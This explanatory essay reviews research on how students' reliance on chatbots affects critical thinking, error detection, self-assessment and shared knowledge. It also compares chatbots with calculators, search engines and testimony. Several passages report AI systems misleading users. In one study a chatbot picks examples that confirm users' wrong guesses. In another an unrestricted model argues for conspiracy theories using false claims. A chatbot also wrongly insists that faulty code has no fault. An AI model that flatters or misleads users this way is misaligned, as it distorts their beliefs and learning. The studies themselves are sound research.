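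For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft surveyed 319 people who use AI in jobs that mainly involve handling information. The respondents described 936 tasks and said whether they had thought critically about each one and whether AI had made the thinking take more or less effort. Questions about particular tasks are probably easier to answer accurately than questions about one's thinking in general.

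People who had more confidence in the AI on a task reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own ability reported more. Many felt that AI reduced the effort of thinking and that their work had shifted from producing material to checking and adapting it. Some said they had trouble improving the AI's answers in fields they did not know well. Willingham's view predicts this, since they would lack the knowledge to see what was wrong.

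People who report putting in less effort have not necessarily become less able. A person who thinks less about a routine email because AI drafted it may be saving her attention for something harder. Lee and colleagues asked people what they did because people find it hard to observe their own thinking. They also point out that someone who uses an AI draft unchanged may have considered it carefully and decided it was good enough. The survey is useful evidence about when people feel they need to check AI's work, but it did not test how well anyone could think without AI.

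### Does any of it last?

Almost nobody has checked whether thinking habits weaken. Liu and colleagues tested people within minutes of removing the AI and say they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days. Gerlich and Lee's team each questioned people only once. Kosmyna's four-month study ended with a fourth session that tested students who had stopped using ChatGPT, but that session involved only 18 people and a familiar topic, and the reports about recall contradict each other.

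Delayed tests have more often measured knowledge or a particular skill, and the results are mixed. The Middlebury students kept their gain for a week, while the Komazawa students who had used a chatbot to create references were still well behind after 14 days. Liu and colleagues also cite a randomised trial by André Barcaui (2025), in which undergraduates who had used ChatGPT for coursework did worse, and the effect lasted.

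The ALEKS study did not follow the same students from practice to test, so it can't show how long any one student's loss lasted. But *PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool for reflecting on one's own AI use, describes what appears to be this study as showing a "durable cost" in later supervised tests.

The Komazawa result shows that a loss can outlast a single session. The test covered only the skill the students had been learning, so it does not show whether they had also become less persistent or less reflective. Liu and colleagues call for experiments that follow people's persistence over many sessions. A simpler start would be to invite their participants back the next morning and give them three problems of a different kind.

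## Do people who rely on chatbots get worse at checking what is true?

To check what is true, a student has to judge claims, for example by deciding whether a headline is genuine or a chatbot's proof is sound. She also has to judge her own knowledge, because she will only look something up if she suspects that she doesn't know it. In many experiments, people did badly at one or the other while a chatbot was helping them. It is much less certain that using chatbots makes people worse at checking afterwards. The main evidence is a month-long study of 67 people, which had no comparison group.

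### A month of judging the news

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, asked adults in the United States and Britain to tell real news from fake in three sessions, two weeks apart. Each item was a headline with a picture, and AI had generated the fake ones. In each session, people first judged four items alone, two real and two fake. They then discussed the same four with a chatbot, for up to nine exchanges per item, and judged them again. Finally, they judged four new items alone. Of the 105 people who started, 67 finished all three sessions and passed the attention checks.

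The researchers instructed the chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o with web search, to persuade people of the right answer. It was unusually reliable because they had dropped the six of 55 items that it got wrong. With its help, people's accuracy rose by an average of 21 percentage points. People who had started with the wrong answer changed it in 81% of conversations.

On the new items that followed, people's accuracy straight after talking to the chatbot was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. Accuracy fell by about 13 points every two weeks on fake items and hardly changed on real ones.

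If people had lost the skill for good, they should also have done worse at the start of the later sessions, before they spoke to the chatbot. Their accuracy at that point was 6.8 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, but chance could explain the difference. Rani and colleagues think that people partly recovered between sessions and that at least some of the 15-point fall came from short-term dependence or tiredness. People may check a story less carefully when the chatbot has just checked four others for them.

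But the study may have been too small to detect a lasting loss. The plausible range for the change before the AI sessions runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a gain of 1.7, so a loss as large as the other one is possible. The gap between the two falls is 8.5 points, with a margin of error of roughly 12 if the two measurements are treated as independent, so the falls are not clearly different either. The study therefore can't really show whether people recovered.

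Another weakness is the small number of items per session. Each person judged only two new fakes at a time, so a single mistake halved their score on fakes. Averaging over 67 people evens out chance mistakes, but not differences between the items. The researchers spread 49 items over the whole study, and the analysis they describe adjusts for differences between people but not between items. If the fakes in the last session were more convincing, accuracy would have fallen without anybody getting worse.

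The main limitation is that no group did the same three sessions without a chatbot. People in such a group might have got worse too, perhaps out of boredom with a 40-minute task that paid $8. Boredom would probably have lowered accuracy on real items as well, which counts against this explanation. Rani and colleagues acknowledge that a control group would help explain the decline.

*Can dialogues with AI systems help humans better discern visual misinformation?* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study of 80 people by the same team. Accuracy rose from about 60% to 90% with the chatbot and was back at 60% on new items without it. Together, the two studies make a fairly good case that being talked out of a mistake by a chatbot doesn't teach people to spot the next fake, though only the later one suggests that it makes them worse at it.

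The OECD says its 2025 PISA results point to a decline in students' ability to distinguish fact from opinion, but chatbots may not be the cause of this or of the general fall in reading scores.

### Correcting a belief without teaching a skill

Chatbots can be very good at correcting particular false beliefs. In experiments published in 2024, Thomas Costello and colleagues asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. A chatbot then responded to their reasons. Rani and colleagues, who adapted the chatbot's instructions for their own study, describe the result as a large and lasting reduction in belief of about 22%.

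In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested why it works by changing one feature at a time in new experiments with 2,193 American adults. The effect persisted when they told people that the AI would try to change their minds, when they presented the conversation as a debate, and when they replaced the conversation with a single tailored message. The effect shrank substantially only when they told the chatbot to persuade without facts or arguments.

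This fits the news study well. A person who learns how aircraft trails form has good reason to reject the theory that governments spray chemicals from planes. If she can explain the evidence herself, she has gained some grounded knowledge. But that knowledge won't help her much in recognizing a fake photograph of a riot.

The truth of the chatbot's evidence also matters. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and told a chatbot to argue either for or against it. In the first of their four studies, which used a model without its usual safeguards, arguing against the theory lowered belief by 12.1 points out of 100. Arguing for it raised belief by 13.6 points, although about a quarter of the chatbot's checkable claims were false. People rated the misleading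 arguments for the theory as stronger than those against it, and rated the chatbot as about equally unbiased whichever side it argued.

Truth did have some advantages. Belief moved by 40 points or more in 16% of the people who heard the case against a theory, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. A second conversation that corrected the false claims more than undid the damage. Instructing the chatbot to use only accurate arguments cut the harmful effect by about two-thirds, and one newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories. But these are mostly ways of making the chatbot more honest, and they don't make its users better at noticing when it is dishonest.

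### When the chatbot teaches a mistake

Checking a chatbot's answers is harder for students because they are asking about things they don't yet understand. Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, built a chatbot to teach introductory statistics and planted factual errors in some of its answers. Their 177 learners, who included college students and older adults, also had an online textbook and a search engine. Every answer had a button below it for reporting problems, and the researchers paid a small bonus for using it.

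According to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), learners had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error. Those who encountered errors got 25 to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60 to 66% on the same problems for learners whose chatbot made no errors. Some people may have noticed a mistake without reporting it, but scores this low suggest that most did not notice. The scores also partly reflect copying, because learners had the chatbot at hand while they practiced. Li and colleagues report that undetected errors also harmed learning and self-efficacy.

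Learners who trusted the chatbot less caught more of its errors. People with little experience of chatbots and people whose first language was not English reported fewer errors. Errors lowered practice scores more for women and for people who knew little statistics than for other learners.

Many learners checked an answer only if it clashed with something they already knew. This is sensible for an expert, because a false statement about her subject will usually contradict something she knows. A beginner knows much less, so she is less likely to check a false answer, even though she has a greater need to check.

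Errors don't always do this much harm. In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues randomly assigned 252 learners working on maths problems to one of four groups. One group got no feedback, and the others got AI feedback that was always right, wrong half the time or always wrong. Learners whose feedback was always wrong improved more than those who got none. They also took longer and felt more confused. Steinbach and colleagues think these learners noticed the mistakes and thought harder as a result. Learners who knew more maths were better at recognising bad feedback.

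The group whose feedback was wrong half the time showed no significant gain. Perhaps users soon stop trusting a chatbot that is always wrong but keep trusting one that is often right. This is speculative, because the published summary doesn't directly compare the half-wrong group with the always-wrong one. If it is right, the errors of a mostly reliable chatbot are more worrying than those of one that is always wrong.

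The kind of error probably matters too. Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues found in *Math Education with Large Language Models* that people learned more from chatbot explanations with arithmetic errors and wrong final answers than from seeing only the correct answer, though less than from correct explanations. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) suggests that arithmetic slips may be easier to see than mistakes about concepts. A student can check a multiplication by redoing it, but she may need another source to discover that a chatbot has explained confidence intervals incorrectly.

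Students can do far better when checking is the whole task. Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, showed 38 engineering students four physics solutions by GPT-5.1, two of them wrong, and asked whether each was correct. The students rejected the wrong solutions 92% of the time. They had studied the subject or were studying it, and they knew from the question that a solution might be wrong. They also rejected 21% of the correct solutions, so some of their success came from general suspicion.

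Deutsch and Oca also report that students who used AI more were worse at detecting errors. But their measure counts all four judgements, and in 16 of the 22 misjudgements, students rejected a correct solution. So heavy users may have been too suspicious rather than too trusting.

The contrast between 15% and 92% suggests that people often fail to check because they don't try. But people who do try can also fail. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people answered questions with ChatGPT, which sometimes gave them sources. In four of the 30 cases where they checked a source, they still agreed with a wrong answer.

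### Fluent, confident and agreeable

People tend to feel that they understand what they can read easily. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) cites research by the psychologists Robert Bjork and Asher Koriat, who found that people were strongly overconfident when material felt fluent. Repeating a statement also makes it seem truer, because it becomes easier to process, and Rani and colleagues note that even people with good factual knowledge are vulnerable to this. Fluency is at least a weak sign of quality in human writing, since confused authors often write confusing prose, but a chatbot's wrong answers usually read as smoothly as its right ones.

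A confident tone has a similar effect. Some of Li's learners assumed that the chatbot knew better than they did and accepted its answers without checking. *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (2025) describes a student whose exercise was to fix faulty code. After several failed attempts, the chatbot claimed that the code had no fault. A beginner has to be quite confident to trust the exercise over the chatbot.

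In a follow-up study, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) had the chatbot express uncertainty in every answer. Learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. When every answer sounds unsure, learners can't tell from the tone which ones need checking. Shorter answers helped learners catch logical errors but did not make them consult other resources more.

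A general warning seems to do less. Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026), in *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, studied 252 seventh-graders in Tokyo who practised algebra with a cartoon fox that gave hints. Some pupils saw a message that the fox could make mistakes, while the rest saw one asking them to read its messages carefully. Pupils who saw the warning asked for more hints, about 1.1 per step compared with 0.75, but made about as many errors and took about as long. The hints were always correct, so the experiment can't show whether the warning would have helped pupils notice a wrong one.

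Chatbots' tendency to agree with their users, known as sycophancy, can mislead people even when everything the chatbot says is true. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested this with a classic puzzle. People saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three must be even. They told a chatbot their guess, and it gave them another sequence that fitted the rule. After three rounds, they gave a final answer.

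Suppose someone guesses that the rule is "even numbers that go up by two", and the chatbot offers 8-10-12. If it had picked an even sequence at random, this would strongly support her guess. If only one random even sequence in 100 goes up by two, the true rule would produce such a sequence one time in 100 and her rule would always produce one, so seeing one should multiply the odds in favour of her rule by 100. But if the chatbot picked 8-10-12 because it matched her guess, she would have seen a sequence like that whichever rule was right, so it is not evidence for her guess.

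Batista and Griffiths prove that perfectly rational people who mistake such examples for random ones will, on average, get no closer to the truth, though they will tend to become surer of their guesses. Their experiment with 557 people had a similar result. Among people who used ordinary GPT-5.1, only 5.9% found the rule, and confidence rose by about 5 points out of 100. Among those who saw random sequences of even numbers, 29.5% found it, and confidence fell by 57 points because most people could see that their first guess had been wrong.

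People who used a chatbot instructed to flatter them did no worse than those who used the ordinary one (11.8% found the rule), so the choice of examples seems to matter more than the praise. The task was abstract and took about five minutes, and people may be less willing to give up beliefs they care about. Still, students often ask a chatbot whether their idea is right, and a list of supporting examples is a poor test of it, even if the list looks helpful.

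### Knowing what you know

Before chatbots, psychologists had found that search engines could distort people's sense of their own knowledge. Matthew Fisher and colleagues reported in 2015 that searching the internet led people to overrate how well they could explain things. Adrian Ward's related work on search engines, published in 2021, concerns "cognitive self-esteem", a person's confidence in their own memory and thinking. *Modeling Changes in Individuals' Cognitive Self-Esteem* (2025) describes evidence that this confidence is higher when people have access to a search engine, though perhaps not for everyone.

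The usual explanation is that people share the work of remembering, as couples do when one keeps track of birthdays and the other of bills, and can mistake their partner's knowledge for their own. They may do the same with a search engine. They may also credit themselves when they succeed with the tool and blame circumstances when they fail without it.

People who use a chatbot could overrate its answer, their score on a task they did with its help, or what they would know without it. Only the last mistake is strictly about their own knowledge, and most of the recent studies measure one of the other two.

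*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on people's confidence in particular answers. The 3,132 participants answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers had chosen questions that their chatbot nearly always got wrong. In the first experiment, people without the chatbot declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 6%. When nothing was at stake, people without the chatbot were right 27.5% of the time and those with it 9.2%. Yet average confidence was about 30 out of 100 without the chatbot and 76 with it.

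Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants didn't know that, and some leading chatbots got most of these questions right fairly often, so trusting one may have been reasonable. The fall in correct answers is harder to excuse, because some people must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right.

When people gained ten cents for a right answer and lost ten for a wrong one, they consulted the chatbot less and were right more often (17% of the time in one experiment, compared with 10% without this incentive). They still declined to answer far less often than people without a chatbot. So people could partly resist the chatbot's advice when they had a reason to, which again suggests that the problem is partly unwillingness.

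*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes two studies, with 246 and 452 participants, in which people solved logic problems like those in the American law school admission test and estimated their own scores. In the first study, AI raised scores by about 3 points, but people overestimated their scores by about 4. The weakest performers normally overrate themselves most, but this pattern weakened or disappeared when people used AI, so a high score no longer indicated that someone could judge their own work.

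Students are more likely to misjudge what they have learned. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with versions that made people do more of the thinking. People who used the ordinary chatbot felt they understood the material well but learned the least. Those who had to explain the material to their future selves found the work more demanding and judged their understanding most accurately. In the Turkish school experiment, students with the plain chatbot also did not notice that they had learned less.

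The news study has a similar result. Rani and colleagues class 27% of their participants as "progressive learners", who began sceptical and came to feel that the AI was teaching them to identify false information. During that time, the group's accuracy straight after the AI sessions fell. The 27% figure deserves little weight, because the paper uses nearly identical quotes from one participant to illustrate two supposedly distinct types.

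Explainer videos can also cause this illusion. *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (2025) found that people who knew little about a topic overrated their understanding after watching one. Doing a demanding task afterwards appeared to make their judgement more accurate. A student who has just read a chatbot's explanation could similarly check their understanding by closing the window and trying to write the explanation out.

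### Fewer errors, same skill

Chatbots make far more mistakes on some tasks than on others. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), human tutors in a British school trial found factual errors in five of the 3,617 messages drafted by an AI tutor. GPT-5.1 got 24% of mechanics questions wrong in Deutsch and Oca's tests, which presented the questions as screenshots.

Models keep improving, so it is tempting to think that checking will soon stop mattering. Suppose a student asks a chatbot 1,000 questions and believes every wrong answer that she doesn't catch. The numbers below are invented:

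| Chatbot and student | Wrong answers | Share caught | False beliefs left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older chatbot, student who checks | 50 | 60% | 20 |
| Better chatbot, student who never checks | 20 | 0% | 20 |
| Better chatbot, student who checks | 20 | 60% | 8 |
| Much better chatbot, student who never checks | 5 | 0% | 5 |

The first two students end up with 20 false beliefs each, but only the first can catch a mistake. Suppose each then hears 100 claims from friends, adverts and videos, and 30 are false. If the first student still catches 60% of the false ones, she believes 12 of them, while the second student believes all 30. A better chatbot gives the second student fewer wrong answers, but it doesn't teach her to recognise false claims.

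In practice, the first student may catch fewer than 60% of the false claims outside her schoolwork, because checking depends on knowing the subject. The student in the last row gets only five false beliefs from her chatbot, which is an important advantage. If the chatbot were her only source of information, she might reasonably decide not to check.

Checking answers becomes less rewarding as chatbots improve. If each answer takes a minute to check, a student spends an average of 20 minutes to find an error when one answer in 20 is wrong, but 200 minutes when one in 200 is wrong. Most people would stop checking, and would then have less practice when an error is serious. It makes more sense to check only the answers that matter, such as the dose of a medicine, but a student has to know enough to tell which those are.

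The sum counts only wrong answers, so it leaves out the kind of harm that Batista and Griffiths found. Their ordinary chatbot gave people examples that fitted the true rule, but most people still became more confident in a wrong one.

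## Is a chatbot different from a teacher, a book, a calculator or a search engine?

People have always relied on tools and on other people's word, and critics have often warned that a new tool would weaken the mind. This history probably provides the strongest objection to the fear about chatbots. If writing, calculators and search engines did less harm than critics expected, the same may be true of chatbots.

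The best-known early warning comes from Plato's *Phaedrus*, a dialogue from the fourth century BC. Socrates tells a story in which the Egyptian god Theuth invents letters and promises they will improve people's memories. King Thamus replies that people who trust writing will stop practising their memory. In the translation at Perseids (1914), he says Theuth is offering pupils "the appearance of wisdom, not true wisdom".

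Plato's Thamus was probably right that people memorise less when they can write things down. But writing also let people build on more knowledge than any one person could remember, so the loss may have been worth it.

Socrates adds that a reader who questions a written text only gets the same words again. A chatbot answers questions, so in this respect it is more like a teacher than a book is. Thamus's worry that people will seem wise without being wise still applies, for instance to the New York University students who handed in good analyses but could not explain them.

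### What calculators did

*Model for meta-analysis of research in education* (Hembree, 1984) combined 79 reports on calculators in schools. Average pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary maths lessons got better at working with paper and pencil. The exception was Grade 4 (about age nine in the US), where sustained use seemed to damage basic skills.

In *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes*, Ellington (2000) updated this work with 53 later studies. Pupils of all ages and abilities did better when tests allowed calculators. Tests without calculators are more relevant to dependence. On those tests, pupils who had used calculators in lessons were better at solving problems, and their basic operations either improved or stayed about the same, depending on age and ability. But Ellington had too little data to say how long the skills lasted, or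 whether pupils could apply them elsewhere.

*The Impact of Electronic Calculators on Educational Performance*, an earlier review of 34 studies, found that calculators improved pupils' computation, especially when allowed in the test, but found little sign that pupils understood the concepts better.

These results are reassuring about calculators, but the pupils in Hembree's and Ellington's main findings used them alongside traditional lessons, not in place of them. Similarly, in the pooled results on AI in maths, gains were larger where AI was added to a teacher's lessons than where it replaced the teacher. Neither set of results is good evidence about pupils who use these tools while doing homework alone.

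How teachers use calculators seems to matter too. *Improving Mathematics in Key Stages Two and Three* (Hodgen, Foster and colleagues, 2018) reviewed the evidence for English schools. According to Research School Network's *From soundbite to sound practice*, the review found that when teachers combine calculators with mental methods, pupils get better at arithmetic in general and are likely to use calculators less, and more sensibly. The review advises against daily use in primary school but favours freer access in secondary school.

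### Does Google make people forget?

Sparrow, Liu and Wegner (2011), in *Google Effects on Memory*, reported four experiments on how computers affect memory. In some, people typed trivia into a computer. They remembered it better if they expected the computer to erase it rather than save it. In another, people answered trivia questions and then named the colours of printed words. After hard questions, they were slower to name the colours of words such as "Google", which the researchers took as a sign that the questions had made them think of the internet.

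The colour experiment has not replicated well. Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated it in 2018 and found no significant effect. Sparrow objected that they had shown people the same words repeatedly and used computer terms from 2006. In *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a “Google Stroop effect”*, a German team tried again with newer words, each shown once. Their data from 89 people were about five times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one.

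The finding about saving has held up better in replication. Schooler and Storm (2021), in *Saved information is remembered less well than deleted information*, replicated it, but only among people who had first done a practice round showing that saving worked. McGill OSS's *Digital Amnesia Has Been Exaggerated* points out that Sparrow's participants had no such practice round, so it is odd that Schooler and Storm's needed one. Still, it makes sense that people rely on a file only if they expect to find it again. If the same is true of chatbots, people will rely on them more as they become more reliable.

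The meta-analysis *Google effects on memory* (Gong and Yang, 2024) pooled 35 comparisons and found a moderate average effect. That average doesn't mean much, because the individual effects ranged from −0.85 to 4.38 standard deviations and the studies covered things as different as people's confidence in their own memory and taking reading exams on a screen.

Even if the Google effect were well established, it would mainly show that people don't memorise facts they can easily find again. One of Sparrow's trivia items was the dialling code for Antarctica, which few people need to know by heart. A search engine also leaves more of the thinking to the student than a chatbot does, but that difference is shrinking because many search engines now show AI-written answers above the links.

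### Taking someone's word for it

Nobody can check everything, and the philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that this is not a failing. He gave the example of a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work alone. If people could know only what they had evidence for themselves, perhaps not even the authors would know their own result. Hardwig thought a person can have good reason to believe a claim if she has good reason to think somebody else has the evidence for it. It may therefore be more rational for a layperson to defer to an expert than to think for herself.

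If a teacher's word can be a good reason to believe something, it is not obvious why a chatbot's word can't be. Philosophers call relying on someone's word testimony, and they disagree about when it gives knowledge. Philosophers in the tradition of David Hume think the listener needs evidence that the speaker is reliable, such as a record of being right. Followers of Thomas Reid think people may believe what others tell them unless they have a reason for doubt, much as they trust their own eyes. Richard Moran argues that a speaker who tells you something takes responsibility for its truth, and that this is part of your reason to believe it.

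On Moran's view, a chatbot is a poor source of testimony because nobody has vouched for the particular answer it gives. The company has not read the answer and usually warns users that answers may be wrong. Reid thought trust is reasonable partly because people naturally tend to tell the truth. It is unclear whether this reason applies to a program trained to continue text plausibly.

Hume's view is more favorable to chatbots. A thermometer can give people knowledge even though it is not a speaker, and a chatbot with a good record could do the same. But it is hard to know a chatbot's record on the question at hand. Error rates vary so much between tasks that a student who has seen a chatbot do well in one subject can't assume it will do well in another.

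Mistakes in a textbook are also easier to find, because thousands of people read the same page. If one teacher notices an error, the publisher can correct it for everyone. A chatbot writes a new answer for each student, so there may be nobody else to notice a mistake in it. Some chatbots link to their sources, which helps only if the student opens them and checks that they support the answer.

Even a trustworthy answer may not bring understanding. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard describes a child who learns from a parent that faulty wiring burned down the child's house. The child knows why the house burned down but does not understand why, because he has no idea how wiring could start a fire. A chatbot is no worse than a parent here, since either can explain how a damaged wire heats up, but the child has to grasp the connection between cause and effect himself. Someone checking a bus timetable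 needs only the information, but a student in a physics lesson is usually there to learn that connection.

### Could a chatbot be part of a student's mind?

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that a tool can be part of a person's mind. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and keeps what he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, whereas Inga remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto's notebook does the same job as Inga's memory, and that he therefore believed the museum was at that address even before he looked. According to *Enacting Media*, this argument applies only if the tool is reliable, trustworthy and accessible.

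On this view, taking away a student's chatbot for an exam could be like taking away Otto's notebook. The exam would measure only part of her mind, and a low score would not show that she thinks poorly when she has her chatbot.

But Otto wrote his entries himself, after accepting that they were true. A chatbot produces things the student may never have considered. In *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024) coin the word "midtended" for this kind of joint production, which lies between what a person creates intentionally and what an extended process contributes.

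Otto's notebook counts as part of his mind partly because he automatically accepts what is in it. The more a student treats a chatbot's answers this way, the less she checks them against reality. She will then accept the wrong ones too, which is overreliance.

In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark argues that humans have always built thinking systems out of brains and tools, and that people who fear generative AI will replace thinking have too narrow a picture of the mind. He mentions players of the board game Go, whose moves became more original after AI had beaten the best humans. But he thinks people need to get better at judging when to trust AI.

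The Go players could already judge a move, which a beginner can't do. Clark doesn't dismiss the risk of a spiral. "Offloading begets offloading – it can happen," he told New Scientist, and he worries about what happens to people who depend on online services if those services fail. He therefore agrees in part with the people who fear dependence, and differs from them mainly over whether a student who does well only with the tool has lost anything.

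### One step or the whole task

Suppose a school wants to take 100 pupils on a trip in minibuses that hold 12 each. A pupil with a calculator has to decide to divide 100 by 12, and then see that 8.33 means nine minibuses. If she divides the wrong way round, she gets 0.12, and she can tell that this is too few minibuses for 100 pupils. A pupil with a chatbot can paste in the question and copy out "nine". If the chatbot makes a mistake, she has no rough answer of her own to compare it with.

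A calculator does one step and leaves the student to judge whether the result is right, but a chatbot can do that part too. With essays, a student who asks a chatbot for a finished piece may skip working out what she thinks, which a spellchecker would leave to her. USC Annenberg quotes Jane Rosenzweig of Harvard's writing centre as saying that "we figure out what we think through writing".

| Source of help | Who answers for a mistake? | Can the student trace the claim? | What is left for her to do? |
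|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | The teacher | Usually, by asking | Most of the work, if the teacher is any good |
| Textbook | Author and publisher | Often, through references | Find the passage, understand it and apply it |
| Calculator | Manufacturer, but not for a badly chosen sum | She can redo the sum | Choose the sum and judge the result |
| Search engine | Whoever wrote each page | Yes, by opening the page | Choose, compare and combine sources |
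| Chatbot | Nobody who has vouched for that answer | Sometimes, through links | Anything from nearly all the work to none |

The contrast is not perfect. Some calculators solve whole equations, parents have always done some of their children's homework, and a student can ask a chatbot for one step and do the rest herself. But a student can now have almost any assignment done in seconds, at little or no cost. A basic calculator can't write her history essay, but a chatbot can, so she or her teacher has to limit how much of the work it does.

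### Should schools just teach different skills?

A common reply is that the skills worth teaching change. Schools stopped teaching logarithm tables once pupils had calculators, and nobody seems to miss the tables. Perhaps schools should now spend less time on drafting and calculating, and more on asking good questions and judging answers.

Relying on a calculator works for skills that nothing else depends on. A pupil who can't find a square root by hand can still learn trigonometry, but the Education Endowment Foundation's *What maths teachers need to know about pupils using calculators* says that pupils who can't quickly recall number facts, such as times tables, may have difficulty with harder maths later. The charity still favours using calculators in lessons.

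Judging answers also depends on knowing the subject, as Li's statistics learners showed, so a school can't drop the subject and keep the judgement.

People can sometimes judge things they can't do themselves, though. Many music critics could never play the concertos they review, but they have listened to a lot of music. Perhaps students could learn to judge proofs by studying many good and bad ones, and write fewer themselves. That would still take years of studying proofs, which a student who just copies a chatbot's answers isn't doing. Schools would need to test such a course before giving up the old exercises.

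### What if everybody learns less?

The tools could also affect the knowledge people share. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which AI gives everyone better advice but society ends up knowing less. The paper is purely theoretical, so it shows only what could happen under certain assumptions.

In the model, a good decision needs both general knowledge and knowledge of one's own situation. MIT Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of an investor, who has to know how shares differ from bonds and how much risk she is willing to take. The model assumes that knowledge of her own situation is worthless without general knowledge.

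People gain general knowledge and knowledge of their own situation through the same effort, but they make that effort to make better decisions for themselves. What they add to general knowledge mostly benefits others. A programmer who fixes a rare bug gets her own system working again, while a public explanation of the fix would mainly help strangers. When AI gives people good advice about their own situations, they have less reason to study, so they add less to general knowledge.

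General knowledge also goes out of date, as new diseases and new financial products appear, so people have to keep replacing it. Call the current stock *K*, the amount that people's learning adds *L*, and the amount of change in the world *d*. (Strictly, *K* measures how precisely people know the general facts.) The next generation inherits:

*K*(next) = 1 / (1/(*K* + *L*) + *d*)

In an invented example, if *K* is 2, *L* is 2 and *d* is 0.25, the next generation also inherits 2, so the stock of knowledge is stable. If AI halves *L* to 1, the next generation inherits about 1.71. If *L* stayed at 1, the stock would eventually settle at about 1.56. But people with less general knowledge gain less from studying, so *L* falls again and the stock falls further.

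Whether this decline stops depends on how strongly people respond to the rewards of studying. The threshold is a 4% drop in study for each 1% fall in the reward. When the stock of knowledge is close to zero, halving it cuts the effort needed to maintain it to a quarter. If people study 2% less for each 1% fall in the reward, halving the stock only halves their effort, so effort falls more slowly than the amount needed and knowledge recovers. If they study 6% less, halving the stock cuts their effort to an eighth, and knowledge keeps declining.

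Below that line, more accurate AI advice lowers shared knowledge without wiping it out. Above it, a society keeps its knowledge only if it starts with enough, and once the advice is accurate enough, knowledge collapses no matter how much the society starts with. In both cases, beyond some level of accuracy, better advice makes people worse off in the long run. According to the MIT Stone Center, the remedy that follows from the model is a temporary moratorium on agentic AI (AI that can act for its user), followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy. In the model, better sharing of what people learn always helps, but in very large communities, squaring the number of people who share knowledge only about doubles the accuracy that the community can withstand.

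*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) points out that nobody has measured how strongly effort responds, so nobody knows which side of the line any real society is on. It also objects to the assumption that AI can't produce general knowledge. That assumption is already false in mathematics, where AI finds new proofs that computers can check. Acemoglu and colleagues do consider the case where AI adds some general knowledge of its own. The stock then settles at a low level instead of zero, though more accurate personal advice still reduces it.

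Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model has no overlapping generations. In the model, each generation chooses once how much to study and is then replaced. In real life, older people who learned without AI can teach younger ones. This should at least slow a collapse, but it may only delay it if the next generation of grandparents grew up with AI.

The best evidence that something like this is happening comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions in public. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* cites a 25% fall in knowledge sharing there. The loss of knowledge may be smaller, because some of the missing questions would have been repeats. Acemoglu and colleagues also cite the ChatGPT brain study as evidence that AI reduces people's ability to remember their own arguments. The study is too small to support that claim, but their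 model doesn't depend on it.

Relying on one system for everything could be a separate problem. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to compare a single global AI with several specialised ones, each trained on local or topic-specific data. In this model, replacing the specialised systems with the global one makes learning worse in at least one area.

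A pupil's fractions homework adds nothing to the world's knowledge, so the first model applies to students mainly through what they later do as adults. Acemoglu and colleagues note that people's effort depends less on rewards where institutions require a minimum amount of learning, as medical schools do with years of training. Schools that require pupils to learn some things without a chatbot would have the same effect.

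## Which students come to depend on chatbots, and why?

Most students now use chatbots for coursework, but they can't all be dependent on them. In Britain, 94% of undergraduates in a 2026 survey used AI to help with assessed work, Information Age reports. In the United States, about one in five college students use AI daily, according to a Gallup poll cited in Axios' *College AI use spikes* (2026). The kind of help students ask for is a better sign of dependence than how often they use a chatbot.

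### What students ask for

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers collected 18 days of conversations with Claude from accounts with university email addresses, and kept the 574,740 that seemed to involve studying or academic work. In almost half of these, students wanted a direct answer with little back-and-forth, according to The Hechinger Report. About 40% of the conversations involved creating something, such as a coding project, and 30% involved analysing something, such as a legal concept.

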